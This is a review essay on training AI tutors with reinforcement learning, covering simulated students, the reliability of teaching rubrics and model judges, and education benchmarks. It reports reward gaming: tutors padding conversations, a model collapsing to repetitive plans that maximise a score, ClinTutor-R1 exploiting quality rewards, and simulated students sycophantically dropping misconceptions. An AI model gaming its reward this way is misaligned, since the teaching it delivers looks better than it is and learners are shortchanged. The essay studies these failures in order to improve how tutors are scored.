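*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) argues that a simulated student's misconceptions are only surface features of the model's text unless they stay stable during a conversation. If the student drops its misconception after any hint, a vague question earns as much reward as a precise one, so the advantage formula gives no difference between them to guide training. The tutor also gets no practice at discovering specific misconceptions, such as a beginner reading 3x as 32 when x is 2. Adak and colleagues point out that flaws of this kind make the tutor look better than it is, either because the student is easier to teach or because the reward favours whatever the simulator happens to respond to.

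Macina and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using a simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B, that really does fail many of the exercises, so it doesn't have to act confused or hide an answer it knows. But a language model's difficulty with a multi-step problem may be nothing like a child's difficulty understanding what 3x means. The researchers acknowledge that their student lacks the working memory, feelings and developmental misconceptions of a human learner. TutorMoments uses the real child's later words to keep its simulated student in character, but thousands of new practice conversations would have no such record.

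### PEARL: an explicit student model and eight rewards

According to *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a simulated student is valid only if its designers specify what it knows and how it learns. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a student along these lines. Their software divides each problem into pieces of knowledge, links each piece to its prerequisites, and records which pieces the student has mastered, updating the record after every exchange. The student also has five traits, including perseverance and attention. Before writing each of the student's messages, the simulator chooses the student's next action, such as attempting a step or going off task.

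To check realism, the researchers showed experts replies to 1,000 real tutoring situations and asked whether each came from a student or a simulator. The experts were right 61.8 per cent of the time for PEARL, compared with 63.3 and 65.3 per cent for two simpler simulators and 50 per cent expected from guessing. PEARL's extra structure therefore made its replies only slightly harder to recognise. The check also covers only how a single reply sounds, so a simulator could pass it even if it learns from explanations very differently from the way a child does.

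PEARL's reward is broader than the earlier ones. A model judge scores the whole conversation on eight qualities:

- accuracy
- not giving away the answer
- completing the lesson
- keeping the mental load manageable
- guiding with questions
- encouraging students to reflect on their thinking
- adapting to the student
- emotional support

If the tutor doesn't complete the lesson, it gets no credit for the other qualities.

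Chang and colleagues use the GRPO formula to calculate a separate advantage for each of the eight qualities, then average the advantages. This gives every quality similar influence, whereas averaging the raw scores would let those that vary most dominate training. But it can also magnify small differences. Suppose one of two conversations scores 0.9 for not giving away the answer and 0.7 for emotional support, while the other scores 0.1 and 0.9. The plain averages are 0.8 and 0.5, so the first conversation ranks higher. With separate advantages, the first gets +1 and −1 and the second gets −1 and +1, so both average zero. The small difference in emotional support cancels out the large difference in giving away the answer. Exact ties are unlikely in larger groups, but developers who care more about one quality would need to give it more weight, which the method allows.

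The researchers first fine-tuned an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on tutoring conversations that DeepSeek-V3.2 had produced, then applied reinforcement learning. The first version of this training lengthened conversations from about 7 rounds to 17, evidently because long conversations were an easy way to score well on some of the qualities. A penalty for extra turns later brought them back to 7.

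With Gemini 3.1 Pro as an outside judge, the average score rose from 69.1 for the original Qwen3 to 84.2 for PEARL. The largest gains were in encouraging reflection, from 37.0 to 82.6, and in not giving away answers, from 41.1 to 76.5. Experienced teachers also compared complete conversations without knowing which tutor was which. They preferred PEARL to the original Qwen3 in 64 per cent of pairs and the original in 31 per cent. They preferred GPT-5.1 to PEARL by 52 per cent to 38.

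PEARL also scored 11 to 15 points higher than the original model with each of three simulated students, two of which it had not practised on. This is evidence that the tutor learned more than the quirks of one simulator. It is weaker evidence of how well the tutor would teach children, because all three simulated students were language models and may share the same faults.

### Training the student too

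In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated students on records of real learners. One learner's record is usually too short to train a model on, so they first trained a shared model on many learners in a subject and then adapted a copy to each individual. They tested the simulators on 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students.

The table compares StudentSim with GPT-5.4, which had each learner's profile in its prompt, on two abilities scored out of 100. Fidelity is how closely the simulator matches what the learner did on new problems, such as which chess move they played. Responsiveness is how often the simulator reaches the correct response after a tutor's guidance.

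| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 23.2 | 51.5 | 71.9 | 90.7 |
| English writing | 51.4 | 56.2 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | 61.2 | 63.8 | 71.0 | 91.8 |

The fidelity results are progress, especially in chess, where the simulator can reproduce the different moves that players chose in the same position. The responsiveness results are weaker evidence of realism. The simulator is scored against the correct response, taken from a chess engine, a teacher's correction or an answer key, rather than against what the learner did after getting help. In chess and mathematics, a language model also wrote the guidance. A simulator that understood every hint at once would get a perfect score, but real learners often misunderstand hints. StudentSim may therefore be easier to teach than real students.

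As a trial, Yang and colleagues used the shared chess simulator to train a chess tutor with GRPO. In each practice exchange, the tutor gives advice on a real player's bad move, the simulator chooses a new move, and a chess engine measures the improvement. The researchers compared this tutor with one trained the same way, but with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and with one that had no reinforcement learning. Eight competitive players rated the tutors' advice.

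| Tutor | Advice free of misleading errors (%) | Guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7 | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6 | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as student | 90.5 | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The more realistic student doesn't account for all of these gains. The StudentSim reward also penalised advice that misdescribed the board and rewarded the intended teaching style, while the GPT-5.4 reward did neither. These two extra parts correspond closely to the first and last columns, where StudentSim's lead is largest. Yang and colleagues reply that both parts work by reading the trained simulator's internal state, which GPT-5.4 does not expose. Even so, a fairer test of the simulators would use the move-quality reward alone for both. The extra parts affect the guidance ratings least, and the difference there is only 0.23 points.

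None of the tutors in these studies taught real students. The chess players rated the advice but did not learn chess from it. Reinforcement learning has helped students in a real course, but it was used to choose their next practice problem, not what the tutor said. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this raised students' exam scores by 0.145 standard deviations.

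## Can teaching quality be scored well enough to train on?

A tutor trained by reinforcement learning can learn the faults of its scoring system as well as its merits. The score therefore has to agree with good teachers' judgement, and still agree after the model has been trained hard to raise it. Keeping that agreement through training is much harder, and few studies check for it.

### From a reply to a mark

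Most scoring starts from a rubric, a written list of qualities that a person or model uses to judge a reply. A reward model doesn't need a rubric because it learns from comparisons between replies.

Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, wrote a rubric that several later studies have adopted. Their benchmark, MRBench, has 192 mathematics conversations that stop at a student's mistake or confusion, and 1,596 replies from seven models and from human tutors. Annotators answered eight questions about each reply:

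- Does it recognise the mistake?
- Does it show where the mistake is?
- Does it reveal the answer?
- Does it give correct and relevant guidance?
- Is it clear what the student should do next?
- Is it consistent with what the student said before?
- Is the tone encouraging, neutral or offensive?
- Does it sound natural?

For most questions the possible labels are "yes", "to some extent" and "no". A tutor's score on each quality is the share of its replies with the desired label.

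Scoring each quality separately shows weaknesses that an average would hide. GPT-4 gave good guidance in 76 per cent of its replies, compared with 67 per cent for expert human tutors, but it revealed the answer in 47 per cent, compared with the tutors' 9 per cent. Maurya and colleagues left it to later work to determine how much each of the eight qualities matters relative to the others. Anyone who combines the scores into a training reward therefore has to decide, for example, how much encouragement makes up for revealing the answer.

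The rubric also counts revealing the answer as a fault in every case. This is reasonable for MRBench's conversations, which are mostly short, but less so when a student has already failed five times.

### How far do people agree?

Raw agreement between two raters is misleading because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

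Suppose two teachers judge whether 100 replies give useful guidance. Each says yes to 50, and they agree on 80. Two people who said yes at random half the time would agree on about 50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If each teacher instead says yes to 90 replies and they still agree on 80, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to −0.11, slightly below chance. Kappa can therefore be low when nearly every reply gets the same label, as *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) notes about one of its own results.

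Pairs of MRBench annotators reached an average kappa of 0.71, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. But the annotators had degrees in computer science, weren't required to have teaching experience, and had all trained on the same guidelines. The kappa shows that people can learn to apply the rubric consistently, but it doesn't measure whether teachers would choose that rubric.

Experts seem to agree less about what a tutor should do than about whether its reasoning is sound. In *Teaching Spell Checkers to Teach* (2025), ten experts rated a tool that explains spelling errors. They agreed perfectly 74.7 per cent of the time on the soundness of its reasoning, but only 26.7 per cent of the time on its choice of teaching action. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, which accounts for some of the difference because nearly all the ratings of the reasoning were at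 the top of the scale. The teachers in TutorMoments also often disagreed about what a tutor should do at a given moment.

Averaging several teachers' ratings makes them much more reliable. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that six experienced tutors' averaged ratings of reply quality had a reliability of 0.81 on one set of conversations and 0.77 on another. By the standard formula, a single tutor's ratings would have a reliability of only about 0.4. One teacher's ratings are therefore a poor test of a model judge, which may disagree with that teacher and still be close to what most teachers think.

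### How far do model judges agree with people?

In the first attempts, Maurya and colleagues used two small models as judges, and on most qualities the models' scores correlated negatively with the human labels. A year later, *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reported on a competition in which over 50 teams tried to predict the human labels for four of the qualities on 1,547 new replies.

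| Quality | Best accuracy (%) | Always choosing the commonest label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the mistake | 88.0 | 73.6 |
| Shows where the mistake is | 76.8 | 58.1 |
| Gives guidance | 70.5 | 53.1 |
| Makes the next step clear | 75.6 | 49.2 |

These results come from the best of many entries on one test set, so they are slightly inflated. Guidance, arguably the quality closest to teaching, was the hardest to judge. The entries also mislabelled 37 per cent of expert human tutors' replies, compared with 20 per cent of GPT-4's, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model to teach like an expert.

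Newer judges show a similar pattern. *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with three doctoral students who had tutored mathematics. GPT-5.4 scored 0.83 for spotting scaffolding after a struggle and 0.67 for spotting a push for rigour, where 1 means finding every instance with no false alarms. The doctoral students also agreed less about rigour, with a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.65 for scaffolding.

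Comparing one model judge with another is a poor substitute for comparing its scores with teachers' scores. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics tutoring with images, two model judges' scores correlated with each other at above 0.98, but the main judge's scores correlated with human experts' scores at only 0.725.

The most relevant test for training is whether an automatic judge can pick the better of two dialogues. Chang and colleagues, who trained the PEARL tutor, had two experienced teachers compare 300 pairs of dialogues and settle their disagreements. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each automatic judge agreed with the teachers' choice.

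| Judge | Close pairs | Clear-cut pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL's reward model | 69.3 | 94.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.0 | 90.2 | 78.3 |
| MathTutorBench's reward model | 45.3 | 50.4 | 50.7 |
| InnoSpark's reward model | 40.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

The last two are reward models made for tutoring, and they did no better than chance. Yet the one from *MathTutorBench* had scored 84 per cent on its own test, according to *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026). On that test, the model has to prefer an expert's improved version of a single reply to the novice's original. Novices tend to correct mistakes by giving the answer, so a model could do well largely by noticing that. The same clue would help little when comparing two whole dialogues. Researchers still use this reward model to measure progress. *Sherpa* (2026) reports that training raised its tutor's scaffolding score on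 the benchmark from 33.1 to 72.0 per cent, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' teaching scores also came from this model.

The column for close pairs matters most, because many of the conversations that reinforcement learning compares are probably similar in quality. Even the best judge in the table would misrank about three in ten of those pairs. Training can still work if the errors are random, since they cancel out over thousands of conversations, but errors in the same direction add up.

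### Do high-scoring replies help students?

A judge could agree perfectly with teachers and still reward replies that don't help students. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) applied the MRBench rubric to feedback on 10,235 pieces of code from a programming course at Berkeley. They compared two GPT-4 tutors with different prompts, one used in autumn 2024 and the other a year later. The later tutor first picked out the student's likely misconceptions from a list written by instructors.

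Both tutors scored 88 per cent or more on every quality, so the rubric hardly separated them. But depending on the assignment, students acted on 64 to 74 per cent of the sentences in the first tutor's feedback and 81 to 86 per cent in the second's. A model judge decided which sentences had influenced each change to the code, and the two groups of students may have differed in other ways.

Immediate success is also a risky target. Students who acted on feedback that revealed the answer applied it correctly 68 per cent of the time in the first year and 79 per cent in the second, compared with 51 and 53 per cent for other feedback. Niousha and colleagues suspect that these students were copying. They also argue that students' use of feedback is a better predictor than the rubric of whether they will call it helpful. Their figures support this only weakly, because by the usual measure of fit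 each was about half a per cent better than a model with no predictors.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared models' teaching scores with adults' gains on practice tests for an American graduate-school exam. Some models that ranked low for their lesson plans, practice problems or conversation still produced gains similar to those from human tutors. The conversation score was based on whether each of six teaching moves appeared at least once in a session, regardless of whether it came at a good moment.

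### When a score becomes the target

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Suppose a tutor's short question deserves a score of 7 and its long explanation a 6, but the judge tends to add 2 points for length. The explanation then scores higher, 8 to 7. Random errors in the judge's scores mostly average out, but the length bonus consistently favours long replies, so training makes the tutor more long-winded.

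This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this usually happens. Early in training, higher scores go with better replies. Later, they stop doing so because training pushes the model towards unusual outputs, of a kind that developers rarely used when building the judge.

*Edu-QuRating* (2026) shows how this can happen with teaching. The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model with different rewards and compared their replies with the original's. The copy rewarded only for educational quality taught better in 78 per cent of comparisons but followed instructions better in only 41 per cent. A tutor trained this way might explain well but ignore the teacher's rules. Adding a reward for length, formatting and following instructions raised the figures to 81 and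 68 per cent. The copy trained on that second reward alone also won 68 per cent of the teaching comparisons, so the judgements of teaching probably depended partly on tidy presentation.

### The Pedagogical Adaptivity Index

A better judge might not have the biases in these examples, but it wouldn't solve the problem that *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) describes. The researchers built a score for adaptive teaching, trained a model to raise it and asked educators whether the teaching had improved.

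Their Pedagogical Adaptivity Index scores lesson plans. A model reads a description of a learner, 80 to 120 words long, and plans five activities. For each activity, it chooses one of four options on five matters:

- how complex the content is
- what kind of thinking the task requires
- how much support the learner gets
- how the learner takes part, for example by listening or by working with others
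- which approach to the subject the activity takes

That makes 25 choices per plan. Each description also implies five facts about the situation: what the learner already knows, how far their learning has progressed, whether they study with guidance, with others or alone, what kind of thinking the goal requires, and what type of subject is being taught. Tables drawn from theories of learning give every option a value between −1 and +1 for each relevant fact. The index is the average over all 25 choices.

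The researchers first audited Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2,000 cases. It averaged +0.29 and rarely scored below zero, but the tables reward several options at once, so random choices also score above zero. On support, Gemini scored 0.245, while random choice would have scored 0.209. Gemini's largest lead over chance was about 0.2, on how the learner takes part.

### Why repetition wins

Take the choice of support for a novice who studies alone. One table scores each option for a novice and another for someone studying alone, and the index averages the two. Directive guidance gets 1.00, complementary support 0.25, coaching −0.50 and support for working independently −0.25. Here are two possible plans:

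| Activity | Plan that fades support | Score | Plan that repeats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Directive guidance | 1.00 | Directive guidance | 1.00 |
| 2 | Directive guidance | 1.00 | Directive guidance | 1.00 |
| 3 | Complementary support | 0.25 | Directive guidance | 1.00 |
| 4 | Coaching | −0.50 | Directive guidance | 1.00 |
| 5 | Independent work | −0.25 | Directive guidance | 1.00 |
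| Average | | 0.30 | | 1.00 |

The first plan hands responsibility to the learner, as good scaffolding should, but gets less than a third of the marks. The index scores each activity separately and assumes the learner remains a novice throughout, so no plan can score higher than one that repeats the best option five times. Better values in the tables might change which option is best, but repeating it would still get the top score.

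### A higher index and lower ratings

Only Google can retrain Gemini, so the researchers fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B. They trained it on 589 cases of the kinds Gemini had handled worst, using the highest-scoring option for every choice as the target. Each target plan therefore repeated the same options in all five activities, and so did every plan the fine-tuned model produced, including those for 200 new cases.

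Thirty-one educators then rated plans from 1 to 5 in two rounds, several weeks apart, without knowing about the index or the training. In the first round, all 38 plans came from Gemini. In the second, the researchers replaced the 30 plans that scored lowest on the index with the fine-tuned model's plans for the same learners, and kept the other eight.

| Cases | Index, first round | Index, second round | Rating, first round | Rating, second round |
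|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 replaced plans | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 unchanged plans | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The steady ratings of the unchanged plans make it unlikely that the educators had simply become stricter.

The index rose even though the model became less adaptive on one of the five choices scored. In the 200 new cases, the fine-tuned model gave every learner the same kind of thinking task, repeated practice. The score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but gains on the other four raised the average from 0.30 to 0.42.

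### How much does the study prove?

The researchers built the repetition into the training targets, so the model copied it rather than discovering it. Most of the change was in the model's last layer, which turns its internal results into words. This is consistent with memorising set answers. The experiment shows what kind of output earns a perfect score and that a model can learn to produce it. Reinforcement learning on a similar score might lead to the same output, or developers might stop the training long before then.

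Repetition may also not be the main reason the ratings fell. The training targets described each choice with one of 100 stock phrases, and the fine-tuned model copied these word for word in 748 of 750 descriptions. Gemini's descriptions had mentioned the learner's circumstances, but the new ones hardly did. When educators named the weakest aspect of the new plans, 19 to 25 per cent complained of repetition, compared with at most 3 per cent for the original plans. Those who complained gave an average rating of 2.2, and the rest gave 3.2, which is still far below the original 4.46. The generic wording therefore probably contributed to the fall, unless many educators disliked the repetition without mentioning it. Pairing the repeated choices with descriptions written for each learner would show how much of the fall was due to repetition and how much to the wording.

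The educators never rated the plans Qwen wrote before fine-tuning. But those plans nearly matched Gemini's on the index and in variety, so the change of model is unlikely to explain a fall of 1.4 points.

The first round of ratings is a bigger problem for the study's main conclusion, that a valid measure can still be unsafe to train on. Ninety per cent of those ratings were 4 or 5, and the Gemini plans that scored worst on the index were rated about the same as those that scored best. Perhaps the educators were too generous for any difference to show. Or the index may never have measured anything they valued, in which case the study shows that training on a doubtful measure is dangerous, which is less surprising.

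The researchers also tried milder training. They made four more versions of the model, each trained to improve only one of the five choices and to keep some variety across activities. These versions avoided the collapse. Three of them raised the index from 0.185 to 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25, and the fourth lowered it to 0.10, while the full training raised it to 0.40. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that almost all of the possible gain requires repetition. But a version that corrects one choice in five would be expected to achieve only about a fifth of the full gain, and two of the four did better than that. Nobody combined the four corrections, so a varied plan with a fairly high index may well be possible. Nobody asked educators to rate the results either.

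The researchers also argue that the rubrics used to train other tutors share this flaw. This is only partly true, because the proof assumes a learner who never changes. In a conversation, the best reply depends on the student's last message, even if a judge scores each reply separately. When the researchers rescored the plans for a learner who progresses from one activity to the next, repetition was the best plan in only 45 of 432 possible situations. The fine-tuned plans' lead over Gemini's shrank from 0.37 to 0.07 but didn't reverse, so the new score didn't match the educators' opinion either.

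Some training rewards score the whole conversation, but they can have other loopholes. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026), a judge reads the full conversation and gives one point for each of five qualities it finds, such as stimulating curiosity. A tutor could earn all five points by showing each quality once and then teaching badly.

### Could the models tell who the learner was?

A model can't adapt to facts it can't identify, so the researchers asked Gemini and the original Qwen to work out the five facts behind each of the 200 new descriptions. They also trained a simple word-counting program on the same task to check whether the text contained the information at all. The table shows agreement with the correct answers, measured by kappa.

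| Fact about the situation | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-32B | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of subject | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Guided, with others or alone | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| What the learner already knows | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Kind of thinking the goal requires | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| How far learning has progressed | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Nobody could reliably tell how far the learner had progressed, probably because the descriptions didn't make it clear. Three of the five choices depend partly on the learner's progress, so the index scored the models on information they didn't have. This may explain some of Gemini's weak result on thinking tasks.

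It can't explain the result on support, because the correct support depends only on what the learner knows and how they are studying. Gemini identified both almost perfectly, yet its choices of support matched the tables little more often than chance. Either it didn't use what it had identified, or it applied a different standard from the tables, which give directive guidance full marks for someone studying alone. Many teachers might also disagree with that scoring.

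### What would a safer score need?

Current scores can detect clear faults, such as revealing an answer or missing a mistake, and training models to avoid those faults has worked. But the scores are not good enough for developers to maximize them in training.

As an easy precaution before training, developers can write out the reply or plan that would get full marks and show it to a few teachers. For the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index, that example would have shown the teachers the same activity five times.

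A score should also cover whole sequences, including whether support fades and the work gets harder as the student improves. Asking a model judge for an overall mark may not achieve this. In *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a judge's marks for whole conversations correlated at 0.907 with its marks for the separate turns, so they added little. More specific questions may work better, such as whether the student did more of the work at the end than at the beginning.

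Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz suggest measuring adaptation directly, with pairs of cases that differ in one fact. A tutor might see the same equation twice, once with a student who can't start and once with a student who has solved it. It would score only if its reply changed in the right direction, so a tutor that treats both students alike would fail.

Some faults should cancel the reward, not just reduce it. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a tutor for medical students, exploited general rewards for "education quality" in early experiments. Its developers then scored progress and teaching method separately and added a veto for unsafe medical content, so that good style could no longer make up for a dangerous error. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes another defence, which leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model never trains against the same list twice.

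Developers can also keep some measures out of the reward, such as how often the tutor repeats itself or refers to the student's own work, and stop training when these get worse. Teachers should rate new conversations throughout training, because a judge whose scores matched theirs on ordinary replies may not match them on the unusual replies that training produces. Six teachers each rating 100 conversations at five points during training would produce 3,000 ratings.

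## Do education-specialised models outperform newer general ones?

Developers who train a model for teaching usually compare it with the model they started from. A school choosing a tutor needs to compare the trained model with the best general-purpose model available, which may teach better. Suppose a base model scores 70 on a test of teaching, education training raises its score to 78, and a general-purpose model released a year later scores 85. The training improved the base model, but the school would still get better teaching from the newer general-purpose model.

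### EduChat, its base and its rivals

*EduEval* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) allows both comparisons. It tested 14 models on 24 kinds of task from Chinese schools, including recalling formulas, scoring essays and resolving ethical dilemmas. One of the models, EduChat, is a version of the general-purpose Baichuan-13B fine-tuned for education.

EduChat beat Baichuan on 20 of 24 tasks and averaged 53.8 against Baichuan's 48.7. Its typical error in scoring essays was less than half of Baichuan's, and it classified classroom dialogue with 20.5 per cent accuracy against 11.5. Its clearest loss was in general logical inference, which is reasoning unconnected to any school subject, where it scored 31.8 per cent and Baichuan 35.3. The gap was almost the same when the researchers put three worked examples in the prompt, so it is probably not a fluke. In reasoning about school subjects, EduChat scored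 7 to 9 points higher than Baichuan.

EduChat did badly against other general-purpose models, coming 11th of the 14. Qwen-14B-Chat, which is about the same size, averaged 68.1, and Yi-6B, which is less than half the size, averaged 57.9. Education training had improved EduChat's weak base model, but not enough to make up for its weakness. All these models are now old, and few of the tasks involved tutoring a student.

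### Nine models in ELBench

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ELBench*, compared seven more recent general-purpose models with two versions of InnoSpark, an education model from East China Normal University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute. Safe-InnoSpark is the version with extra safety training. The benchmark has four modules:

- General capability has 894 questions on knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.
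- Safety has 1,000 items, including harmful requests and attempts to trick the model.
- Basic education has 45 tasks, such as explaining a concept, planning a lesson or guiding a simulated student through a problem.
- High-level cultivation has 1,000 items on educational judgement. In half of them the model chooses the best response to a classroom situation, and in the other half it writes something, such as feedback.

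All scores are out of 100.

| Model | General capability | Safety | Basic education | Educational judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.4 | 70.2 | 94.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 94.4 | 75.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.9 | 78.5 | 92.7 | 69.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 86.6 | 83.0 | 89.7 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 69.5 |
| InnoSpark-235B | 74.2 | 78.0 | 87.5 | 65.9 |
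| Safe-InnoSpark | 68.0 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5 | 89.7 | 84.9 | 71.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 83.2 | 89.5 | 79.2 | 75.0 |

Both versions of InnoSpark scored about 87 on basic education, 5 to 7 points behind the three leaders but ahead of two general-purpose models. The InnoSpark models came last on educational judgement. Shi and colleagues had a similar result with earlier models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.5 on their tutoring dialogues, while the model they had trained on such dialogues scored 37.0. Their model had 7 billion parameters, though, so it was probably much smaller than Claude.

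ELBench has only 45 teaching tasks, so small gaps between models' scores mean little. If a model's scores on the tasks typically lie 15 points from their average, that average is uncertain by about 4 points either way. The lead of Gemini and GPT-5.4 over InnoSpark is therefore more reliable than the order in the middle of the table, where DeepSeek V4 Pro and InnoSpark are one point apart.

### The same wrong answers

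The low scores for educational judgement come partly from mistakes that nearly all the models made. The multiple-choice half has 500 questions, each with four options, one of which experts consider best. Jiang and colleagues analysed ten models' answers to these questions, one more model than in their main results. On 105 questions, at least eight of the ten chose the same wrong option, and on 53 of those, all ten did.

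In one question, the goal is to teach responsibility after a classmate is bullied. The experts' answer tells the student that standing by is itself wrong. All ten models chose a softer reply that asks the student to consider another person's perspective. Jiang and colleagues describe this as putting teaching style ahead of the stated goal. The models tended to pick whichever option was gentler, longer or more Socratic. In some cases, a model identified the experts' answer as correct in its written reasoning, then rejected it as too direct.

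That explanation covers 58 of the 105 questions. The other 47 ask which skill a scenario illustrates, and the models mostly chose the skill whose name shared words with the scenario, an error unrelated to teaching style. Some of the experts' answers may also be debatable, since many teachers would start with perspective-taking after a bullying incident. There were 87 questions that no model answered correctly, and it would be worth asking teachers to answer those without seeing the key.

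Language models may tend to use gentle questioning regardless of the teaching goal, and education training may not remove this weakness. Developers often use language models to write and score the training dialogues, which could pass on the same tendency.

### Does safety training make teaching worse?

Across the nine models, those with higher safety scores tended to have lower basic education scores. The correlation was −0.83, where −1 would mean that the scores fall on a straight downward line, and it stayed between −0.88 and −0.79 when the researchers left out any one model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training a model to refuse requests makes it less open, and that good teaching needs openness.

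The difference between American and Chinese developers may explain much of this pattern. A quarter of the safety items are requests that a model should refuse, and some of these concern Chinese norms on subjects such as state governance and religion. The three American models refused 40 to 50 per cent of the requests, while DeepSeek's two models and GLM-5.1 refused at least 94 per cent. The American models also refused fewer of the requests that would be harmful in any country, though the gap was smaller. The same three American models are also the best at basic education. Among the six Chinese models alone, the correlation in the published scores is about −0.57, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

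The two versions of InnoSpark provide a better test because they are closely related. Safety training raised the safety score from 78.0 to 87.6 and left the basic education score almost unchanged, from 87.5 to 87.3. The trend across all nine models would predict a fall of about 6 points in basic education. General capability did fall by about 6 points, which may have been due to the safety training. One pair of models can't rule out a trade-off between safety and teaching elsewhere.

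### What did specialisation add to InnoSpark?

ELBench doesn't show whether education training improved InnoSpark, because it doesn't include the general-purpose model that InnoSpark started from. If that model would have scored 80 on basic education, the training added about 7 points, but if it would have scored 90, the training made it worse. InnoSpark could trail Gemini in either case.

*EduAlign* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) offers separate evidence that this kind of training helps. It used reinforcement learning to make two sizes of Qwen2.5 more helpful, personal and creative in educational replies. Education researchers and doctoral students then rated replies to 200 questions, mostly about education, without knowing which model had written them. They rated the trained version above the original on all three qualities at both sizes. But the training had rewarded these same qualities,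 so the ratings don't show whether the trained models are better at teaching.

Tan, Hao and Zhou worked on both ELBench and *EduAlign*, which ELBench cites as its source for InnoSpark. ELBench's 45 teaching tasks come from ELMES, an evaluation system that Shanghai Innovation Institute's page *InnoSpark HPC RM 32B* lists among InnoSpark's own products. The same page says that the first InnoSpark was built on Qwen, and the judge in ELBench was also a Qwen model. If anything, these connections should have helped InnoSpark, which makes it more believable that it trails the leaders. They are also a reason for caution about Jiang and colleagues' description of InnoSpark as among the strongest education models available, because other education models might do better.

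### A later test that includes the bases

In *OmniEdu*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen on 69,999 examples, about 61,000 on education and the rest general. Each education example came with an instruction describing the behaviour it was meant to teach, an idea borrowed from LearnLM. The table compares the largest version with its base model and three general-purpose models. Scores are percentages except for LongTutor, which uses its own scale.

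| Test | Qwen3.8-27B (base) | OmniEdu-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum structure (K12-Bench) | 52.1 | 63.1 | 48.6 | 48.5 | 55.0 |
| School exam problems (MDK12-Bench) | 46.0 | 57.8 | 54.7 | 57.5 | 63.6 |
| Tutoring (TutorBench) | 58.6 | 59.4 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 63.7 |
| Scaffolding (MathTutorBench) | 57.2 | 78.7 | 10.5 | 87.9 | 20.0 |
| Teaching with a student's history (LongTutor) | 2.74 | 3.02 | 1.89 | 2.72 | 2.17 |

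OmniEdu beat its base model on all five tests, and on each test it also beat at least two of the three general-purpose models. A specialised model small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware can therefore compete with leading general-purpose models released around the same time, at least on tests like these.

The tests favour OmniEdu in some ways. Its training data included collections named after TutorBench, MathTutor and LongTutor. Liang and colleagues removed any examples that overlapped with the test questions, but OmniEdu was still trained on similar tasks, and the general-purpose models may not have been. Several of the OmniEdu researchers also created K12-Bench. The scaffolding scores come from MathTutorBench's reward model, which did no better than chance when Chang and colleagues tested it on picking the better of two whole dialogues. Leading models' scores range from 10.5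 to 87.9, which suggests that the reward model is responding to a particular style of reply.

OmniEdu gained less than a point over its base model on TutorBench, which may be the most sobering result. The smaller versions appear to have gained far more on scaffolding, with the 9-billion-parameter one rising from 14.0 to 75.3 per cent. But they started from models that had only been pre-trained, so part of that rise probably comes from learning to reply as an assistant.

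### What the training can cost

Fine-tuning adjusts the same numbers that a model uses for everything else, so better teaching can come with worse performance on other tasks. EduChat, for example, got worse at logical inference. Septend reports in *Qwen Inno 35B v1* that a version of Qwen3.6 fine-tuned to power a personal learning assistant gained 3 points on the developers' own education test but fell from 85.2 to 81.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

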